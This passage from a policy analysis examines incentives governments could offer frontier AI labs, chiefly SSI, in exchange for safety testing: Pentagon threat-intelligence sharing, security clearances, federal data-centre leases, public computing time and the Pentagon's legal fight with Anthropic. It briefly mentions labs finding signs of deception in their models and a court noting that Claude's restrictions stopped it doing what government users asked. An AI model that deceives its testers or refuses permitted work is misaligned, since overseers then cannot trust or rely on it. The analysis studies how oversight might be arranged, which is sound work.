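Officials also need to know what they are protecting. RAND's levels do not show which models need which level, because that depends on what a model could do if stolen. The Cipher Brief's piece argues that officials should learn about internal models, even those that companies never intend to release, because otherwise Chinese hackers could know more about them than American leaders do. On this view, protection has to include some testing. A government cannot sensibly decide how much protection SSI's models need until somebody has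 measured how dangerous they are.

The government should probably divide the help. Every frontier lab should get urgent warnings, basic advice and an investigation after an attack. Slower and more expensive services, such as staff vetting, repeated security tests and help with secure buildings, could go only to labs that allow regular tests of their strongest internal models. SSI would still have a reason to agree to testing, since it can't easily get these services elsewhere, and the government would not have to threaten to ignore a theft.

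This offer also has an advantage over a grant or a contract if testers find that a model is more dangerous than expected, because the government then has a reason to guard it more closely. SSI would therefore not need to hide a model's abilities to keep the protection, though it might still hide them to avoid being asked to stop its research.

A bad finding about the lab's conduct is harder to handle. If testers found that SSI had ignored signs of deception in its models, ending the security help would put the public at greater risk without fixing the deception. The government would need another penalty, and the obvious one for a lab with no customers is to tell the public. Agencies used to guarding secrets may not want to do that, so they could agree with the lab at the start that a body outside the NSA would publish a short summary of each test, leaving out anything that would help a thief.

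## Classified threat intelligence and clearances: the US defence contractors' programme

The Pentagon has traded information about hackers with private companies since 2008. It tells defence contractors about the hackers who attack them and asks them to report what they see on their own networks. According to ExecutiveGov, 16 firms took part in the first year. The scheme, now called the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, has about 1,300 members. A lab that sells no products could use the information as easily as a defence contractor could, but it would have trouble joining, and the Pentagon gets far less in return than a testing body would need.

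### What each side shares

The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center runs the programme day to day. Kalka, the official in charge, reports in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem* that it produced 1,260 threat reports and 131,000 technical signs of attack, such as the address of a hostile server, in the year to September 2025. Members also get free analysis of malicious software. The centre checks the logs of more than 350 of their firewalls and blocks about 46,000 threats a month. Kalka says 95% of its threat data is not sold anywhere, which would matter to a lab that can afford any commercial service. However, the figure comes from a presentation meant to recruit members, and rare data is not always useful.

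The programme encourages members to report suspicious activity in return. The centre analyses the reports, removes the company's name and warns the other members. Under the rules in eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), part of the government's online code of regulations, the programme asks little else of members. They need not act on anything they learn, and either side can leave at any time. Membership is not supposed to help or harm a company's bids for Pentagon contracts.

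The strictest rules protect the government's information. A member may use it only on computers in the United States and share it only with US citizens on its staff, unless the Pentagon grants an exception. These rules would exclude any foreign researchers SSI has in Palo Alto, as well as its Tel Aviv office, even though a hacker could get in through that office.

The Pentagon must also protect trade secrets and any details that identify members. But it may share these with criminal and counterintelligence investigators and organisations affected by the incident, or for national security purposes. The public can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, in which case officials notify the company.

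Kalka said in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) that sharing reports anonymously had built trust with members. Anonymity would protect SSI less, because only a handful of companies could report an attack on a frontier model in training, while an anonymous report from the programme could come from almost any of its 1,300 contractors.

Taking part costs members very little. A company that applies, sends five reports and attends four day-long meetings spends about $4,600 in staff time in its first year, based on the Pentagon's estimates in the Federal Register's *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2024). In the earlier invented example, deep testing cost the lab $12 million. Companies' willingness to trade a few reports for intelligence is therefore weak evidence that they would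 trade access to their models for it.

### Who may join

Until 2024, members needed a facility clearance, official approval for a company to hold classified information. The Pentagon dropped this condition for basic membership, partly because it excluded so many applicants. Ineligible firms sent 10% of applications in 2016 and 45% in 2022. The change raised the number of eligible companies from about 12,000 to an estimated 80,000.

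Few contractors have joined the programme. The Pentagon forecast 2,580 members by the second year, but in May 2026, just over two years after the new rule took effect, it had about half that many. A brief pause in admissions may explain some of the gap. Many small contractors may also never have heard of the programme, or may not think free intelligence is worth the paperwork.

A company still has to be a defence contractor. The definition covers anyone who has accepted "any type of agreement" to provide the Pentagon with research, supplies or services. The company must also have computers that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information connected with that work. SSI has no known agreement of this kind. A testing agreement with the US centre would not count, because the centre is part of the Commerce Department. An agreement with the NSA might count, because the NSA is part of the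 Pentagon and could perhaps treat testing as research or a service.

### Late reports and uncertain benefits

Contractors' most important incident reports are required by their contracts, whether or not they have joined the voluntary programme. Contractors that hold sensitive defence information must report an intrusion affecting it within 72 hours, keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days, and give investigators access to equipment on request. The voluntary exchange mainly adds reports of less serious incidents.

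The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) that contractors sent more than 1,500 mandatory reports and 4,371 voluntary ones from 2015 to 2021. The voluntary reports averaged about 620 a year across all contractors, while the Pentagon's 2024 forecast assumed five a year from each member of the programme.

About half of the mandatory reports arrived more than four days after the company discovered the incident, and a fifth took more than 20 days. In 55% of all mandatory reports, the company did not know whether the attack had succeeded. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because a company can't find out much within the three-day deadline. But several contractors found malicious code from the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation that spread through software updates, and did not report it because they had not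 seen it run. Only the official in charge of each company's contract, not the Cyber Crime Center, had the power to enforce the deadline.

GAO has since marked its recommendation for fuller and faster reports as implemented, citing free security services and briefings for contractors. It did not publish new figures on how late the reports are.

It is harder to tell whether the programme makes companies more secure. GAO did not compare break-ins at members with those at other contractors. Kalka's presentation credits a related scheme, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses in contractors' systems, with saving about $1.3 billion in 2025. That figure matches the average cost of a data breach multiplied by the 128 weaknesses repaired, a calculation that assumes each weakness would otherwise have led to a breach.

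The best independent evidence comes from a 2011 Pentagon pilot that used classified NSA data to recognise malicious code aimed at about 20 companies. Halfway through, the deputy defence secretary said the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions (Miles, *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, published by the military's own press service). A Carnegie Mellon University study for the Pentagon found more limited benefits. The data was at first "stale when deployed", and in many cases stopped nothing that the companies could not have blocked themselves, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. Companies with weaker defences had the most to gain.

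In the earlier hypothetical example, intelligence would have to cut the lab's yearly risk of theft by more than 0.2 percentage points to make deep testing worthwhile. A timely warning that spies were about to recruit an employee could easily do that, but a list of old computer viruses probably would not.

### How clearances work

Basic members get unclassified intelligence. To receive classified reports electronically, a company needs a facility clearance at the Secret level or above, approved storage, and access to the Pentagon's secure communications.

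A facility clearance covers a company, while a personal clearance covers one employee. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most facility clearances. According to its *FAQs*, people cannot apply for their own personal clearances, which generally last only as long as the holder works for a cleared contractor and is likely to need one. A researcher cleared at an aircraft maker could not simply bring the clearance to SSI. Even cleared staff may see only the classified information they need for their work.

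The table compares the main requirements in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* with what is publicly known about SSI.

| Requirement for a facility clearance | SSI's position |
|---|---|
| A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself | No known sponsor |
| The company must need classified information to meet a government requirement | No known contract or agreement that creates such a need |
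| It must exist under US law and be located in the United States | The Palo Alto office could probably qualify, but not the one in Tel Aviv |
| Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat officer must hold clearances, and the two officers must be US citizens | The chief executive would probably face a background investigation, and SSI would have to fill two security posts |
| Foreign owners or partners must not have too much influence | Unclear, because SSI has not published a full list of investors |

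SSI would fail the first two requirements. DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap* explains that the agency looks for a "bona fide need" connected with a classified contract, so wanting better protection does not count. A sponsor does not guarantee a quick answer. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that DCSA gives no timetable and was returning 67% of application packages as incomplete in December 2025.

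Foreign investors can cause trouble without owning most of a company. Under eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), officials ask whether a foreign interest could influence decisions in a way that exposes secrets, and the remedy depends on how much power it has:

- If the investor has no right to a board seat, the board may only have to pass a resolution that keeps it away from classified information.
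- If it has a right to a seat but not control, the company may need a formal security agreement and an outside director who is a cleared US citizen.
- If it controls the company, it may have to accept tighter restrictions or hand its votes to cleared US citizens.

Alphabet and Nvidia, SSI's best-known corporate backers, are American, so foreign investment may be a small problem. But officials could ask whose money is in the venture funds that back SSI, and a new foreign investor could raise the issue again later.

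A clearance also brings inspectors into the company. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out about 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 financial year, less than 40% of those it was required to do. These inspectors check how well a company guards the government's secrets, so inspecting SSI would not necessarily show them how its models behave.

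### Ways in without a defence contract

SSI might be able to get a sponsor without selling anything. Under the rules, a licence, grant or other agreement counts as a "classified contract" if the work requires classified information. The rules also cover cooperative research, in which a federal laboratory contributes staff or equipment but pays its partner nothing. The US centre's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, so an agency could argue that some of a lab's staff need clearances to take part. The agency could request a limited facility clearance, which covers a single agreement and ends when it is no longer needed, but it would have to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. It is unclear whether any agency has done this for an AI testing agreement.

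Agencies can also give individuals access to secrets outside the facility clearance system. The manual does not mention one-day briefings, but this power could allow them. An official could meet SSI's chief executive in a government building and describe a planned attack, without handing over any documents. That would work for a specific warning but not for a steady supply of intelligence, because SSI would have no approved place to keep it.

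The third route is through the Department of Homeland Security, which can clear people at companies that run critical infrastructure and share classified information with them about cyber threats. The department does most of the work of a company security officer, according to the rule's text in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, which would suit a lab with 50 employees. But eCFR defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that "incapacitating or destroying" them would do serious national harm, and gives banks and power plants as examples. If hackers shut SSI down, nobody outside would lose a service. The danger is that they might steal a model and leave the lab running, which the definition does not obviously cover. The government would probably have to name frontier AI as critical infrastructure, as ARI has proposed, or write a separate rule for it.

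### From incident reports to testing

An incident report describes what a hacker did to a lab, and perhaps what the hacker took, but not what the lab's models can do. SSI could report every attack on time without ever mentioning that it had built something dangerous. Reports also arrive after an attack, when it may be too late to protect the model.

Offering threat intelligence in return for testing would require a new class of member, because the present rules admit only defence contractors. An AI developer could qualify by agreeing to regular tests of its strongest internal model. The US centre or another body with AI expertise would have to run the tests, since the Cyber Crime Center specialises in hacking.

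The right to leave at any time would also need to change, because under the present terms SSI could collect intelligence for a year and resign the week before its first test. The government could hold the first test before it begins sharing classified intelligence and ask participants for several months' notice before they leave. Someone would also need the power to enforce the testing schedule. GAO found that only contract officials could enforce the deadline for incident reports, and a lab without a contract has no such official.

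Governments should give urgent warnings whether or not a lab agrees to safety testing, for the reasons that apply to other emergency protection. In return for testing, they could still offer regular briefings, detailed reports on hostile groups and help with monitoring networks. SSI would want these services less than a warning of an imminent attack, so they would probably work better as part of a larger offer that included staff vetting.

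### What secrecy does to scrutiny

Suppose testers and five cleared SSI employees learn in a classified session that a model can help design a weapon. The five could not explain this to their 45 or so colleagues, who might include the researchers best able to fix the problem. They could recommend restricting access to the model but could not fully explain why, so a board member without a clearance would have to take the recommendation on trust.

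Officials can also take access away. They can end a facility clearance when they decide it is no longer needed, and a person whose temporary clearance they withdraw cannot appeal. If an outside tester embarrassed an agency, officials might retaliate by claiming that the next project didn't need a second opinion. There is no public evidence that this has happened in AI testing, but a tester would find it hard to prove. A lab that depended on classified intelligence would have a similar worry, and might avoid criticising the officials who supplied it.

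Outsiders have had little chance to check the existing exchange. The Pentagon gave Congress the Carnegie Mellon study but did not publish it. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for records of government monitoring of contractors' internet traffic. The Pentagon shows the standard membership agreement only to companies that have applied and qualified. When someone asked it to publish the agreement before the 2024 rule, it referred them to its factsheets.

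Some of this secrecy would exist without any swap, however. If a model produced a correct design for part of a nuclear bomb, no responsible tester would publish it, and the law would forbid it. If the lab's staff had no clearances, nobody there could learn why the answer was dangerous, and the finding would be no more public.

But the design can be kept secret without hiding everything related to it. The testing body could announce that it had found a serious weapons risk, when it told the lab, and whether the lab had dealt with it by the agreed date. A cleared auditor could check that the withheld details needed to stay secret. GAO's 2022 report is a fair precedent because it gave the public precise figures on late and incomplete reports without exposing any contractor's secrets.

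A finding that SSI had ignored signs of deception in its models would rarely involve a government secret, but it could become hard to publish if the testers learned it in a classified session alongside secret material. Testers should look for such problems separately, on unclassified systems, and at least some of them should never have held a clearance.

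## Land and power in return for testing: Executive Order 14141

For six months in 2025, the American government had a policy of leasing land for AI data centres only to companies that agreed to work with its testers. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, and President Trump revoked it in July. Defence contractors who receive classified intelligence owe the government only incident reports, whereas these leases had a condition about AI models, including ones a company never released. The condition could therefore have applied to a lab like SSI, although it required less testing than a short summary suggests.

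### What developers would have received

The Pentagon and the Energy Department each had to look for at least three sites for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could train a model about as good as the best of its day. Companies would bid for the sites, and the winners would lease the land and own whatever they built on it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), called for the winners to aim to start construction by the beginning of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

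The main attraction for developers was speed. A developer usually needs permits from several agencies and a connection from a power company, and any one of them can delay the project. The order directed agencies to prioritise these sites, with the goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. The Pentagon would study the environmental effects of AI data centres in general, so that the review of each site could be shorter. The Energy Department would list underused points where a data centre could join the grid and work with grid operators on upgrades.

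Developers had to pay market rent, as well as the costs of environmental reviews, new power lines and eventually dismantling the site.

SSI would have had trouble winning a lease. Officials had to consider each bidder's plans for "commercializing or otherwise deploying" what it developed at the site, including model weights, and SSI may do neither for years. The order also asked officials to choose at least one qualified bid submitted by a group of small or medium-sized organisations. SSI would have needed a partner to bid this way, and it is very small by revenue but not by its $32 billion valuation.

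### What they had to accept

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten sets of terms for the leases. The table shows the ones that matter most to a lab with no products.

| Clause | What the lease would require | What it would mean for SSI |
|---|---|---|
| (ii) | Enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | A large extra cost, unless a partner built the power supply |
| (iv) | Government security standards for everything at the site, including model weights | Useful protection, with some inconvenience for researchers |
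| (v) | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | Contact with testers, on terms still to be negotiated |
| (vi) | Reports on investors, and limits on any that officials considered a security risk | SSI would have to tell officials who owns it |
| (vii) | Recurring assessments of what the models mean for national security, and a commitment to give the government access to them | A lab that sells nothing might have to supply the armed forces |
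| (viii) | Plans to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms | Outsiders might use the same site as SSI's secret models |

The testing duty in clause (v) was weak. It required the company to sign a memorandum of understanding "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations", but did not say when the first test had to happen, how much the testers could see, or whether they could publish. The order also set no standard, so no model could fail. A company might have met the literal terms of its lease by signing the memorandum and giving testers a login to an old model.

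The order was stricter about hardware than about testing. The Pentagon had to issue regulations, with "appropriate penalties", to protect the computers at its sites, and the Energy Department had to impose much the same rules where the law allowed. The order set no matching penalty for obstructing a test. Officials could also leave out any of the ten terms if they decided the term did not serve national security or the public interest.

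The recurring assessments in clause (vii) came closer to real scrutiny, since they would have continued as long as the company used the site. But the clause did not specify how often they would take place or how much the company had to show. It also provided for government access to the models at market rates or better. SSI might have objected to this more than to the tests, because the government would have become its first customer.

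The best part of the testing duty was its scope. It covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a lab could not avoid it by never releasing anything. The institute's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, provided for access to major new models around their release. The order did not itself impose a serious testing duty, but officials could have required much more in a lease, such as a test every six months.

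The order also left a gap for SSI, which uses other companies' computers, because the testing duty fell on companies "owning or operating" the data centre. The company supplying SSI's computers could have signed the memorandum without having any right to show testers SSI's models. To close the gap, the government's lease would have had to require that company to put the same duty in every customer's contract.

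### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House criticized the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the testing memorandum, which the new order did not replace.

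Under *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the government would still provide federal sites, speed up permits and look for ways to support large projects with loans, grants or tax incentives. A data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Interior and Energy Departments must consult the Commerce Department about which companies get land. Commerce houses the US testing centre, so it could ask for a testing agreement at that point, but the order doesn't require it to.

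Executive Order 14141 was revoked before its terms could be tried at an Energy Department site. The order called for bids by the spring and winners by the end of June 2025, but in April the department was still asking companies whether they were interested, in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*. It chose four of 16 possible sites on 24 July, the day after the revocation, and asked for bids that autumn, so there is no evidence on whether developers would have accepted the testing memorandum or how officials would have enforced it.

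### The sites on offer since

The new bidding rules concern whether a company can build and pay for a data centre. The Department of Energy judges proposals on technology, finance and plans for getting permits, and leases the land "as is, where is", according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. At one site, Idaho National Laboratory, bidders could discuss paying in kind by giving the department computing resources, according to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*. The department could have invited them to offer testing access in the same way.

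The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio that was not one of the four sites. In March 2026 the department announced a lease to an affiliate of SB Energy, which is owned by Japan's SoftBank. The plan is for 10 gigawatts of data centres and 10 gigawatts of new power generation (Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*). OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts for 20 years, and Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and supporting its credit (Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). Draft local terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment on 18 November still name OpenAI as the tenant, in up to 17 buildings.

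The other sites are less advanced:

- At Paducah in Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra will build the power supply, with completion due in 2031. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) does not name an AI company as a tenant.
- At Savannah River in South Carolina, the engineering company Amentum is negotiating a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
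- At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the department has turned down all proposals for now. It wanted to concentrate on completing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, which it had not finished by late August, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.
- In Idaho, bidding closed in November 2025, and there is no sign yet of an AI company taking a site.

The public terms for these sites do not include a testing condition for any of them. At Portsmouth, the Department of Energy (2026) lists what SB Energy promised in return, including help with the nuclear clean-up, $4.2 billion for power lines and $40 million for local communities. The leases could contain a testing clause, but the department would probably have mentioned it, since it advertised the community money. OpenAI already lets the US centre test its models under a separate agreement, and nothing public suggests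 that OpenAI would lose its place at Portsmouth if it ended that agreement.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's computing will be on federal land. Forster found that SB Energy's permit applications covered just over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant. If the government attached a testing duty only to the federal site, a lab could train its most secret model on private land nearby, so the duty would have to cover the lab's strongest model wherever the lab trained it.

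### Public computing time

A government can also offer time on computers it already owns. The main American program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on problems such as fusion and new materials. Outside partners must pass security vetting, but the order does not require them to submit their models for safety tests.

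Companies do not need a product to take part. Among the 24 organisations that signed up in December 2025 were Periodic Labs and Project Prometheus, two start-ups that had not yet released anything. SSI was not on the list. The work has to serve the mission's scientific goals, so a partnership would not leave SSI free to train its own general model as it chose.

The national laboratories also run competitions for computing time that companies can enter. Winners pay nothing if they intend to publish their results, but generally pay the full cost if they want to keep them secret. SSI would have to start publishing or pay, and if it paid, it might as well use a commercial supplier.

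Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, was its largest machine when it opened in July 2025. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. Researchers and companies in Britain apply for computing time for particular projects, so SSI would probably need a British partner or office.

These machines are large by university standards but small next to what AI companies buy. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting all of Isambard-AI for a year would cost about $120 million, less than 2% of what SSI has raised. A year's use of a tenth of the machine would be worth about $12 million, just above the $10 million that made deep testing worthwhile in the earlier hypothetical example. Britain would have to take that computing time away from its own scientists.

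The biggest American plan for public computing is Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips that the Energy Department announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. But OpenAI's first 800 megawatts in Ohio could run about 400,000 chips, assuming each needs two kilowatts, including cooling. SSI already has Nvidia's help to expand its computing power, and Nvidia has not publicly asked it to accept safety tests in return. Public computing time could still persuade a start-up with $20 million and no rich backer to accept testing, though such a start-up is less likely to be training the most dangerous models.

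### When power is scarce

Grid power and permits are harder to buy than chips. Even OpenAI has to wait until 2028 for its first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth, which will come mainly from the existing grid. The rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines, and construction will continue until 2032. Local politics can also stop a well-funded project. Pounds reports that both counties around Oak Ridge were bringing in two-year bans on data centres, though these do not apply in the city itself. Officials are using federal land partly to overcome such opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ).

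But a federal site does not always come with power. In Idaho, the Department of Energy refused to share its electricity network or water rights and provided no fibre connection, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. It mainly offered land and quicker environmental review. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* also stated that applicants would pay for everything. Paducah is more attractive because it already has transmission capacity, water and fibre.

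SSI could not develop a site like this alone. The Paducah project will cost more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts. At that price, the roughly $8 billion SSI has raised would pay for about 144 megawatts, leaving nothing for salaries. SSI would almost certainly rent space from a developer, as OpenAI is doing, and may prefer to let Nvidia or Google deal with the power companies.

The government could therefore reserve part of each site for labs that accept testing. Suppose Brookfield had to keep 100 megawatts at Paducah for such labs, at the normal rent. This might be worth a great deal to a lab that could not find power elsewhere. If the lab spent $400 million a year and a shortage would halt its research for six months, the delay would waste up to $200 million, or 20 times the amount needed to make deep testing worthwhile. A lab with a good supplier would gain almost nothing. SSI seems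 to be such a lab for now, though that could change if it needs a gigawatt.

A long lease gives a lab less reason to hide problems than most other inducements do, because once the lab has moved in, officials cannot easily evict it over a test result they dislike. But this also makes it hard for them to put pressure on a lab that stops cooperating.

Patronage is a greater risk when officials choose who gets the land. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said in the department's announcement that he had "personally advocated" with the energy secretary for the Paducah project. That is ordinary work for a politician, but it shows how a lab might try to get a site with easier testing terms. Publishing the same terms for every bidder would make this harder.

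### Does the offer add to the danger?

More computing power generally lets a lab train a more capable model, so a government that offers it in return for testing may bring forward the dangers it wants to test for. If a lab gets its next model a year earlier, testers and lawmakers have a year less to prepare. Under Executive Order 14141, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would provide the land, and the Commerce Department would do the testing. This separation would have spared the testers from negotiating rents, but they would still have been part of a government that wanted the data centres built.

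An offer of computing power can persuade a lab to accept testing only to the extent that it gives the lab more computing power than it would otherwise have, or gives it sooner. If a rich lab can get the same computing power elsewhere at the same time, as may be true of SSI, the offer gives it no reason to accept testing. Restricting the computers to safety research does not fully prevent the offer from adding to the lab's training capacity, because the lab could then move its own computers from safety research to training.

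A better reply is to release the power in stages, with conditions on each. Large sites already grow in stages, and Amentum is negotiating a phased lease at Savannah River. A lab might get 50 megawatts when it signs a testing agreement. It would get the next 50 only after testers had examined the strongest model it trained with the first 50 and the lab had fixed any serious problem they found. The lab would then have a reason to cooperate for years, and a dangerous result would slow the lab down by delaying its next 50 megawatts.

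Stages based on electricity alone would miss some of the lab's progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If that continued, the lab could do eight times as much with the same computers by the end of a two-year stage. The agreement should therefore require a test whenever the lab trains a much stronger model, even if it has not asked for more electricity.

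Stopping a stage would also be politically hard. Under the draft terms in Pike County, local schools and other public bodies would receive about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation, and nothing for one that SB Energy never builds. Lenders would also hesitate to finance a campus if a test result could leave half of it empty.

The government could avoid much of this by letting the developer finish every building on schedule and restricting only what the lab may use. If a lab failed to fix a serious problem, the developer would rent the next 50 megawatts to someone else. The schools would still get their money and the developer would still get its rent, so fewer people would have a reason to press the testers for a good result. The next tenant would need to accept the same tests, or the power would go to a lab that nobody had examined.

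## Military contracts: the Pentagon's deals and its break with Anthropic

A government can also pay a lab for its models or its research. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with four frontier labs. Within eight months it was trying to remove one of them, Anthropic, from its supply chain, after the two disagreed over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models. The dispute was not about safety testing, and Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department remained in place.

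### The 2025 awards

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into the department's work, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won awards with the same ceiling that summer. The Pentagon did not have to spend the full amounts, and it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it signed that agreement.

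Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company held a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it, partly with prompts that imitated real work. Anthropic did not supervise these tests. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company until March 2026.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

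Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

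Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he threatened to either declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply it.

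Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close", but the two sides never signed it.

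About two months later, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, as Insurance Journal noted in a report on the Commerce Department's May testing agreements.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because a challenge under one of the laws had to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The table shows what had happened to each measure by late November.

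| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | No federal customers | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | No dealings with any company that supplies the military | Lin struck it down, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Exclusion from national security systems | Lin struck it down on 27 August |
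| Designation under a 2018 law | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | The appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

Lin found that the 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not pose that risk. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had not first given the company a chance to respond.

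The appeals court disagreed about the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not switch off a model that the Pentagon was already using, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

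Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

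If the ruling stands, it could affect any supplier that trains its models to refuse dangerous tasks. A future secretary could label such training as manipulation, even if the lab had been open about it. SSI would face this risk only once it signed a contract with the Pentagon.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon is justified in wanting to choose its own suppliers, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to do so. Commanders need to know that a system will work during an operation. Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

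Michael also had in mind an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. An officer might still wonder what would happen if the company objected next time. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

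Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do, so "lawful" use might still allow mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on both uses for about two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

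Both sides could have had most of what they wanted if the Pentagon had accepted that offer. The Pentagon would have found a supplier that agreed to its terms, and Anthropic would have kept its limits but lost up to $200 million. Punishing Anthropic is much harder to defend than deciding to stop buying from it.

### What a military customer can cost

Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement. A lab considering a contract therefore has to account for the risk of a costly dispute with the customer. If a lab sees a 5% chance of a dispute that would cost it $2 billion, its expected loss is $100 million, half the maximum value of an award like Anthropic's.

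SSI has no revenue to lose, but it depends on other companies for chips and data centres. Google, whose chips it has used, also supplies the Pentagon. Under an order like Hegseth's, Google would have to choose between SSI and its military work. Lin first blocked Hegseth's order 27 days after he issued it, which is a long time for a lab in the middle of training a model. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers had meanwhile interpreted the measures more narrowly, telling Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

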